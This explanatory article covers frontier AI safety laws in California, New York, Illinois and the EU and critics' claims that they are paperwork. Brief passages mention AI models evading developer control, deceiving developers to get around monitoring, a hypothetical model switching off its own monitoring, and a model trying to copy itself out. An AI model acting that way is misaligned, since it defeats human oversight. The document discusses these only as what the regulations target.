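# Box-ticking criticisms of AI safety rules by industry opponents and safety advocates

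## The rules at issue and who calls them paperwork

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" AI models, the most capable ones, and the European Union has its own rules for them. These laws mostly require procedures. A company must write down how it assesses severe risks, publish the document, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California passed the first of the state laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois borrowed much of its wording.

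Industry opponents and safety advocates often dismiss these duties as paperwork, though they may not mean the same thing by it. The companies, investors and free-market writers who make the complaint mostly want to remove duties. Some researchers and campaigners who worry about dangerous AI make it too, but they want to build on the same duties with stronger ones, ideally rules under which somebody tests whether a model is safe before its public release.

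### Three types of rule

A city that wants less food poisoning can order every restaurant to keep a temperature log. A cook reads the fridge thermometer every four hours, writes down the number and shows the book to an inspector on request. This is a process mandate, a rule that requires a firm to carry out or document a procedure but doesn't specify the result. A restaurant with a perfect log can still serve bad chicken. The box-ticking critique is the claim that firms can satisfy a process mandate on paper without becoming any safer.

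The city could instead swab the chicken and keep the restaurant shut until the bacteria count falls below a set number. That would be a substantive standard, which sets a level of safety that a firm must be shown to meet, normally before it sells anything. The cook can choose how to meet the standard, but the city needs a test that finds the bacteria and a limit it can defend.

The city can also ignore both the fridge and the chicken, and make the restaurant pay when diners fall ill. Under liability after harm, the owner chooses the precautions, and the threat of a bill gives them a reason to choose good ones, provided the diners can trace their illness to the restaurant and the restaurant has the money to pay.

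Cities use all of these rules at once, and actual laws also mix the types. SB 53 resembles an unusual version of the log, in which large AI developers write and publish their own safety plans and risk a fine for departing from them.

### How company policies became legal duties

An AI company's safety framework is a document that says how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The core of a typical framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a capability it would consider dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for that capability, which safeguards it will add if a model has it, and who inside the company reviews the results before release.

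At first, no law required companies to write these documents, and a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such documents.

California made the promise a legal duty. The legislature explained why in the statute's opening findings, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory and standardized.

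SB 53's design came from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, outlined a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical knowledge. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get some means of checking. On this account, SB 53 exists largely to produce information. Legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so an early law should at least equip legislators to write a better one.

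### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law also addresses a narrow range of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by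 evading the control of its developer or user. Other laws cover harms such as biased hiring software and leaked personal data.

Within those limits, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that addresses ten topics. They include the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute lets the developer decide how to address each topic. For instance, a developer has to explain how it defines a dangerous capability, but the law doesn't prescribe a definition. It also has to describe its use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for that use. It must review the framework every year, and when it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That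 provision doesn't require changes to make the framework stricter.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller companies need to include only a way to contact them, the release date, supported languages, types of output, and intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A system card, the long technical document developers already tend to publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

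Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

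The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the smallest annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, which makes the law stronger than a pure filing requirement. Still, SB 53 is a process mandate,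 since no provision states how safe a model must be or lets an official block a release, and a developer can be fined for a violation whether or not anybody was harmed. The law doesn't change existing rights to sue.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 companies are still preparing for them.

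| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Code expected of signatories since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
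| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Outside check | Developer describes its own practice | Developer describes its own practice | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of new models, with an exception |

Older descriptions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act can mislead. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compared SB 53 with the version of RAISE then awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. That version prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a substantive standard, and carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, on the New York State Senate site, repeals the whole article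 and replaces it with one built around transparency and reporting.

The final law, which Hochul signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the remaining differences. Under New York's law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a period that can begin once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write regulations, including further reporting duties, without new legislation.

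Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether New York also expects a fuller framework. Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote in January that it does, in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the model-testing organization METR. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' framework requirements as identical.

Illinois kept the common core and added an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but is not required to decide whether the model is safe. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form and charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme. Its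 fines match New York's. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Kodama and Chen explain that the EU AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have trained a model deployed in the EU using at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office can grant waivers. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the act's requirements.

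The Code is still mostly about process, but it is more specific than SB 53 about how well a company must carry that process out. Evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Companies must bring in independent external evaluators for a new model unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Their security must protect against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. The risks they must assess include harmful manipulation. They must report theft of model weights within five days, even if no one has been injured.

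Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, and that all three states would accept compliance with equivalent federal standards as meeting some of their own requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

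### The people making the complaint

"Industry" is a loose name for one side of this dispute. It includes trade groups that lobby for many technology firms at once, most of which will never train a frontier model. One such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has followed these laws closely, in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). "Industry" also includes investors. While SB 53 was still a bill, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) objected in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that many state AI bills require "complex, costly administrative processes". This is the paperwork complaint, though they don't call it that.

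Free-market institutes supply many of the arguments for light regulation, but they disagree about these laws. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* draws on more than 1,500 AI-related bills to warn that "misguided mandates" are spreading through the states. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light-touch federal rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53 because of its limited scope. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

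Not all of the frontier developers who have to do the paperwork oppose it. OpenAI has endorsed the three-state model as the basis of a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the technology lobbyists who fought the Illinois bill.

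On the safety side, researchers study how models fail and how to test them, while advocacy groups campaign for legislation. Many of them never use the word "paperwork". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues simply that the law does too little. The group says transparency and verification may reveal an imminent catastrophe, but a federal law would also have to give officials the power to respond.

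A safety-minded developer belongs to both camps. Anthropic must comply with these laws and can be fined under them, but it also warns that models like its own could cause catastrophes. If one of its employees calls a rule box-ticking, that could be a regulated company's complaint about cost, a safety researcher's worry that the rule misses the danger, or some of each. Some people have also moved from policy work into industry or government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write the California report and then the Carnegie study of how to carry out SB 53, and now works at Anthropic. Another of the Carnegie study's writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

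## Four different complaints called box-ticking

A critic who calls a safety rule box-ticking may mean that the duty is empty, that it is wasteful, that it takes effort away from other work, or that it gives false assurance. A rule can have any one of these faults without the others, and each needs a different fix. The restaurant's temperature log illustrates all four.

A duty is empty if a firm can meet it in full and change nothing. Suppose the city requires a temperature log but sets no maximum. The cook honestly writes down 50°F six times a day, which is too warm for raw chicken, and keeps serving it. The complaint holds only if a firm can comply by describing whatever it already does. It may hold for one firm and not another, since a cook who never used to look at the thermometer now has to. The remedy is to add content to the duty, such as a maximum temperature or an inspector who can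 reject a bad log. Emptiness is a weak argument for repeal, because an empty rule that costs nothing does no harm.

SB 53 gives this complaint some support. According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose and only required them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the law also holds large developers to their own commitments, as Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges. The group calls transparency insufficient rather than empty. An insufficient duty still does some good, so it makes sense to keep it and add to it.

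A duty is wasteful if it costs more than the safety it provides is worth. To show this, a critic has to estimate the benefit as well as the cost, and the benefit is very hard to estimate when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a reporting duty costs AI developers a combined $10 million a year. If it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, it would break even on property damage alone. Nobody has a good way to measure a change that small, so people who agree about the cost can still disagree about whether the duty is wasteful. The natural remedy is to make the duty cheaper, for instance by letting one document satisfy several states' requirements, and to repeal it if even the cheapest version costs more than it is worth.

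Displacement of effort means that compliance work takes the time of people who would otherwise reduce risk. Whether this complaint holds depends on who does the paperwork. If an AI company hires two more lawyers to write its filings, its safety researchers may lose very little time. The complaint holds if the researchers write the filings themselves, the company can't easily hire more of them, and the work they put off would have reduced more risk than the filing does. The remedy is to require fewer filings from those researchers or let them reuse more of the documents they already write. SB 53 does some of this by accepting a system card as a transparency report. Safety advocates have reason to be careful with this complaint, because the pre-release tests that many of them want would probably take more of the same researchers' time than a written report does.

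A document gives false assurance when people know about it, believe more than it supports, and drop a precaution as a result. For example, diners see a certificate in a restaurant's window and stop noticing the state of the kitchen. With AI, the precaution might be a customer's own testing or a legislator's bill. The remedy is to have someone check the document's claims, or to state on it that nobody has. If neither is possible, people may be safer without the document.

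Displacement and false assurance are the more serious charges. An empty or wasteful rule may cost money without improving safety, but a rule that distracts safety staff or gives the public false confidence can leave people in more danger than having no rule.

### How courts came to accept forms as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Her work explains how a firm can comply in form only, and how a judge can later treat that formal compliance as proof that the firm behaved well.

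The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what counted as compliance. According to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, she identified ambiguous wording, rules about procedure and weak enforcement in 1992 as the conditions that leave firms in this position. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as an antidiscrimination policy, a grievance procedure or an equal-opportunity office. When one of these survived a legal challenge, other employers copied it.

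But a company can open an equal-opportunity office and then ignore it. Many employers gave these offices no real authority over decisions that might be discriminatory. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance, which means adopting the formal structures a law calls for without changing practice. A manager may do this in good faith, believing that having a grievance procedure is enough to deal with the problem.

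A judge usually can't observe why a manager fired someone, and so looks for signs of whether the employer acts fairly. By the 1980s, formal policies were familiar in large organizations, including those where many judges had worked. Employers' lawyers had advised their clients that such policies would protect them, and they made the same argument in court. Some judges began to treat a policy as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, although no civil rights statute required one. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues use the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which courts gradually adopt companies' own ideas of what compliance looks like.

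In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a court recognized defects in a company's harassment policy but still ruled for the company, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do". An employee had said that her supervisor harassed her. The policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not guarantee protection against retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it.

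Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested whether employers win more often when judges reason this way. They recorded how judges treated each policy or procedure in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge "deferred" to a policy by using it as a sign of fairness without seriously asking whether it worked. Other things being equal, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each policy that a judge deferred to, and about 70 percent lower for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that a judge had examined and approved. Deference also became more common, appearing in 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999.

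The causation could run the other way, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policy to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues can't exclude this, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole link. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held in a type of early ruling where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor.

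Judges don't always defer. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company cited its anti-nepotism policy when it refused to promote a woman who was married to another employee. The court found that the company had not applied the policy to many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

SB 53 has much in common with the laws Edelman studied. It mostly regulates procedure, leaves the key thresholds to the developer, and sets fines that are small for a company of this size. According to the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, Edelman also blamed a lack of clear outcome measures and legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers who tell firms what will count as compliance, in *Working Law* (2016). Krawiec sees the same conditions in financial regulation, and frontier AI seems to have them too, since there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

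SB 53 has an advantage over civil rights law here, because a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, whereas an employer could ignore its own grievance procedure without necessarily breaking any civil rights statute. The danger Edelman described would more likely arise in an ordinary lawsuit after an accident, where a developer could present its published framework as proof that it had been careful. A judge who reasoned as in *Leopold* would be satisfied by the framework's existence, while one who reasoned as in *McDowell* would ask whether its thresholds made sense and whether staff had kept to them.

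### How a check can miss the thing it is for

The judges in Edelman's research often failed to check, and Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied what can go wrong when people do. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread far beyond financial accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and environmental performance. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver.

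Suppose a government wants to know whether a hospital's surgeons are any good. The auditor can't watch every operation and may not be able to tell good surgery from bad. But the auditor can check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing complications and whether signed minutes show that the reviews took place. So the auditor examines the hospital's system for supervising surgery instead of the surgery itself. Power calls this the "control of control". The hospital learns which records the auditor wants and produces more of them. The auditor certifies that the system is in order, and the public hears that the hospital has passed, which sounds like a judgment of the surgeons.

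Power describes two ways an organization may adapt to an audit. In "decoupling", the hospital gives the audit to a small office and leaves the surgeons alone, so the audit changes nothing on the wards. In "colonization", the audit reaches the wards, and surgeons begin to shift time from other work to whatever leaves a good record. Either way, a reader who mistakes a certificate about supervision for a certificate about surgery gets false assurance. If a scandal follows, people tend to blame that audit and demand a more thorough one, so the checking expands.

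The third-party compliance audits that Illinois will require could fall into this pattern. A developer could set a reckless threshold for dangerous capabilities, keep to it exactly, and get a clean report.

In a mid-1990s article for The Independent, Power wrote that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, because without strict outside oversight there is a strong tendency toward fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had let a narrow type of audit crowd out other ways of holding people to account. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses the criticism that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases where the problem had already appeared. Such cases can show how audits fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) presents a milder theory than his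 earlier work, arguing that auditing doesn't inherently undermine the values of the work it examines and may even add to them.

### Can a rule be both toothless and crushing?

A critic can consistently describe the same rule as useless and as a heavy burden, because a rule can require a lot of documentation without requiring any change in practice. A city could make restaurants have every page of their temperature logs notarized, yet accept any temperature. Restaurants would have to do a lot of paperwork but could comply without storing food any more safely. Perault and Ramaswamy's objection to costly administrative processes is consistent with the view that those processes achieve little.

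Critics contradict themselves when they say both that firms can comply with a rule without changing anything and that the same rule will force them to build their models differently.

Both statements could be true if they apply to different companies or different times. A duty might add no work for the leading developers, who already do what it requires, but be hard on a newcomer. SB 53 limits this problem by exempting smaller companies from its heavier duties. New York's new office can add reporting duties by regulation, so a critic could reasonably call the law easy today and fear that it will become burdensome.

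A rule can also force a change that helps nobody, such as months of testing for a danger that a model plainly doesn't pose. A critic can fairly call that rule burdensome and useless, but not empty, because it makes companies do something they otherwise wouldn't. Paperwork can also delay a model's release without changing the model. SB 53's transparency report is due by the day of release, so a company that hasn't finished the report has to hold back the model.

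Safety advocates face the same test. Someone who says that SB 53 changes nothing can't also warn that companies would become less careful if California repealed it. They can still consistently defend the law as a way to inform officials, which is largely its purpose. Officials may learn something they need to know from a duty that changes nothing inside a company.

### One filing and its possible readers

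SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are a good test case for these complaints. AI companies often use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, before they release it. The model has no transparency report at that point, so the summary may be the state's only routine source of information about it.

The Reason Foundation approves of SB 53 overall but criticizes one requirement in particular, that companies file quarterly summaries with the Office of Emergency Services. It worries that companies will supply data that "checks the box", and it objects that they must file "even when nothing has changed". Reason warns that the summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers unless the office analyzes and shares the information in ways that improve its understanding of risk.

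Reason is describing a likely habit more than a fixed requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a summary of "any assessment" of such risk and lets developers propose a schedule other than quarterly. The provision has no instruction for a quarter in which nothing changed. A company that had made no new assessment could argue it had nothing to summarize, though a cautious legal department would probably send something anyway.

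A developer might send the office a one-page summary every quarter. In the latest one, it might write that it assessed its internal models, that the risk remains low, and that nothing has changed since the last summary.

The page commits the company to a claim, even though the provision sets no minimum level of detail and the company can write the page without changing a model or a safeguard. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could be penalized for writing "nothing has changed" if its engineers had just watched a model switch off its own monitoring. The threat of a penalty depends on someone who knows the truth telling the state, which is one reason the law protects whistleblowers.

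The page is unlikely to displace much effort at the company, since summarizing an existing assessment takes little time. It could more plausibly displace effort at the Office of Emergency Services, which seems to be what Reason means by sludge. If ten developers file every quarter, officials receive forty nearly identical pages a year, and the one that matters may look like the rest. The law allows for a remedy, since a developer could propose to file when it adopts new models instead of every quarter.

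The summaries are confidential, so the public can't draw false assurance from reading them, but it may take comfort from knowing that the state receives them. The California Legislature ordered the office to review developers' incident reports, but for the summaries it only required the office to create a confidential channel and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The anonymized public reports that the office must begin issuing by January 2027 cover critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' overview, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. It is therefore unclear how the office would share what it learns from the summaries, as Reason hopes it will.

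The page's value depends on who reads it. If nobody does, the duty achieves nothing and whatever the company spent on the page is wasted. If a clerk logs it and a senior official then tells legislators that every developer has reported low risk, the page does harm, because legislators who might have asked questions no longer see a need to. But an analyst who compares it with the company's earlier summaries might notice that the company has since begun using a far more capable model. The claim that "nothing has changed" would then be surprising and a good reason to call the company.

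The analyst's options after that call matter as much as the reading. If the page is false, the attorney general can sue. If it leads to an honest account of a growing danger, officials can question the company and warn others in government, but SB 53 doesn't let them order the company to stop using the model. A safety advocate could read the same summary and conclude that the state needs that power.

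The Reason Foundation also warns that if the reports turn into routine filings, California's experience could push legislators "toward heavier tools". Supporters of light regulation therefore have their own reason to want someone at the Office of Emergency Services to read the summaries closely.

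## The argument for fewer rules

Across their separate texts, the companies, investors and trade groups that oppose these laws make an argument with five steps, though they seldom present all five in one place.

1. The law mandates procedures. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that neither New York's RAISE bill nor a California bill on biased AI had a single provision that strengthened protection against harmful AI. They saw only protocols, evaluations, disclosures and audits.
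2. Procedures don't make models safe. Perault and Ramaswamy doubted that such requirements had any correlation with safety. A malicious developer, they argued, could keep offering harmful technology as long as it also ran a compliance operation.
3. Procedures cost money and time. The AI Alliance, an association that counts IBM, Meta and Oracle among its members, warned that RAISE would create a bureaucracy that distracts from existing work on risk. Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, quotes the association's phrase for the new duties, "layers of busy work".
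4. No better rule is available now. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, rejected the obvious alternative, government review of models before release. He argued that nobody can predict how a model will behave across a nearly infinite range of uses, so a certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security".
5. Legislators should therefore drop the law, narrow it or not pass it. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked Governor Hochul to veto RAISE on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade group. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), made the same request on the same day.

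None of these critics makes all five claims in these texts. Lyons, for instance, was writing about a possible White House order, almost a year after New York's legislature passed RAISE. But each claim depends on the ones before it, and the critics give the fourth much less attention than the others.

The first premise is true of SB 53 and of New York's final law, but not of the RAISE bill that Perault and Ramaswamy were criticizing. That bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that summer. Perault and Ramaswamy knew this, since later in the same essay they warn that a developer in Washington State could become unable to release an open-source model because of how somebody else used it in New York. A ban on release is more than an administrative procedure, even if, as they might reply, blocking the model would protect nobody.

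### What compliance would cost

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) tried to quantify the third premise. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) criticized a version of RAISE that was still in committee and asked for laws that put effective risk mitigation ahead of "regulatory theater". He had leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year work would require the equivalent of about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

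At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year of paperwork would cost about $214,000 to $562,000. RAISE at that stage covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the paperwork would add 0.2 to 0.6 percent to the training cost of the cheapest model covered. The assumed rate is about twice the $100.61 an hour that a California study, cited in an earlier article by Rinehart, used for a lawyer's time. The highest rate in that article was $395 an hour, for a contract software engineer, which would raise the top estimate to about $1.1 million.

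These hours are guesses. Rinehart had introduced the method three months before in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), where he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates for three other rules. The closest to RAISE was a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The official estimate worked out at 333 hours per company, compared with 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart didn't compare any of these estimates with the hours a real company had spent.

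Rinehart acknowledged this in the first article, where he called all the estimates "heroic" and said that the models' answers weren't definitive. In the article on RAISE, he took the disagreement among the models as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be, but it is at least as likely to mean that the models' estimates were unreliable. Official figures aren't a good standard for checking them either. Rinehart cites a federal review of paperwork estimates that found one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

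The estimate may be too high because it may count work that developers already do. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote RAISE, said most AI companies would have to change little. Anthropic said much the same when it supported SB 53.

It also leaves out several costs that could be far larger than staff time, including delay and penalties. If a new model would earn $1 billion in its first year, each week spent waiting for a document postpones about $19 million of revenue, more than thirty times the top estimate for the paperwork. Rinehart estimated that the bill's fines would have run from $5 million to $15 million for a model at the $100 million threshold, though a company would pay them only if it broke the law, and New York has since cut the maximum to $3 million.

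A company's own documents could also be used against it in a lawsuit. Out of Control's newsletter essay *More on SB 53* objected to a provision in the bill for quarterly board briefings on every whistleblower disclosure. It argued that plaintiffs in many kinds of corporate cases could use those briefings to claim that directors knew about a problem and ignored it. Companies would then act to protect themselves, producing "box-checking governance, not better safety practices". If so, the briefings could make a company less safe, because people write less in memos they expect a hostile lawyer to read. The essay proposed sending the disclosures to a committee of the board, passing on only the important ones, and keeping the summaries out of private lawsuits.

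Perault and Ramaswamy worry most that compliance costs will burden small companies more than large ones. Large companies employ hundreds of lawyers, while a startup may not have one. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers every company, but it has less force against laws that reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed.

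Other industry opponents objected to the exemption for small developers, so no bill could have satisfied both groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued in a joint letter that small companies can also build dangerous models, and they pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces much of the letter.

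### Fines without harm

As SB 53 approached its final vote, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted a policy analyst who had written about the bill for the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group. The analyst complained that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacked clear standards.

Critics are right that a developer can be fined when nobody has been hurt, but their account of the fines is incomplete. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework or for misleading people about it. Cities fine restaurants for broken fridges before anyone gets food poisoning, and few people think the inspector should wait. Safety advocates would agree with the critics that standards are missing, and would offer to write some.

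The joint letter complained more narrowly that SB 53 "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". In the bill, $1 million was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. The groups' worry about honest mistakes was still reasonable, and they proposed giving companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalize it. That would work well for a missing web page but badly for a safety incident report, which is most useful while officials can still respond to the incident.

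The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the best case that reporting can take effort away from safety. In a letter to the legislature, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), it warned that a developer would have to write reports "as an incident is unfolding". The engineers who understand what a model did are probably the same people who are trying to stop it. But SB 53 requires little in the first report and lets the company amend it later. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. An engineer could supply that in an hour, although legal review might take a week at a cautious company.

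*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that opponents had also complained privately to State Senator Scott Wiener's office. They said his bill, SB 53, would force companies to file needless paperwork and reveal trade secrets, and would add to a patchwork of state laws. This account is secondhand and doesn't identify which company made which complaint. A year earlier, many of the same groups had attacked Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, for the liability it would impose. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

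That may be unfair, because Wiener had written a different bill and it would have been odd to keep complaining about provisions he had removed. A better test of the opponents' sincerity is whether they would accept any rule of this kind.

### The danger of choosing the wrong procedure

The best argument for fewer rules is that legislators are writing them before anybody knows which safety practices work, and a procedure can remain in law after the reason for it has gone. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 1998 law on children's safety that names the fax machine as a valid way for parents to give consent. They also point out that New York's legislators had to amend RAISE within months of introducing it to deal with distillation, in which a developer uses one model to train another.

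Safety methods change as well. Rinehart observes that leading companies increasingly rely on systems outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers and software that monitors conversations. Suppose that a few years ago a state had required developers to test, before every release, whether the model alone refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A company that now relied on a filter would still have to run the test. Its staff would know that the test was no longer very informative, but someone would have to persuade the legislature to repeal the requirement.

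A procedural requirement can also become an obstacle over time. Albergotti reports that OpenAI warned California's lawmakers they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, is a disclosure law that looked like a simple requirement to consider the environment before building something, but opponents of new housing learned to stop construction by suing over flaws in the reviews.

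On this view, a government that waits to write AI rules still has laws against harm. Fraud is illegal whether someone uses a chatbot or a telephone, so a law against it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. The R Street Institute (2025), the Chamber of Progress and several other groups urged New York to enforce existing laws against misuse instead of regulating models in advance. Lyons adds that lawsuits would show which designs and uses cause injuries, and that companies could base their safety standards on the results. Legislators could then write the procedures that worked into law.

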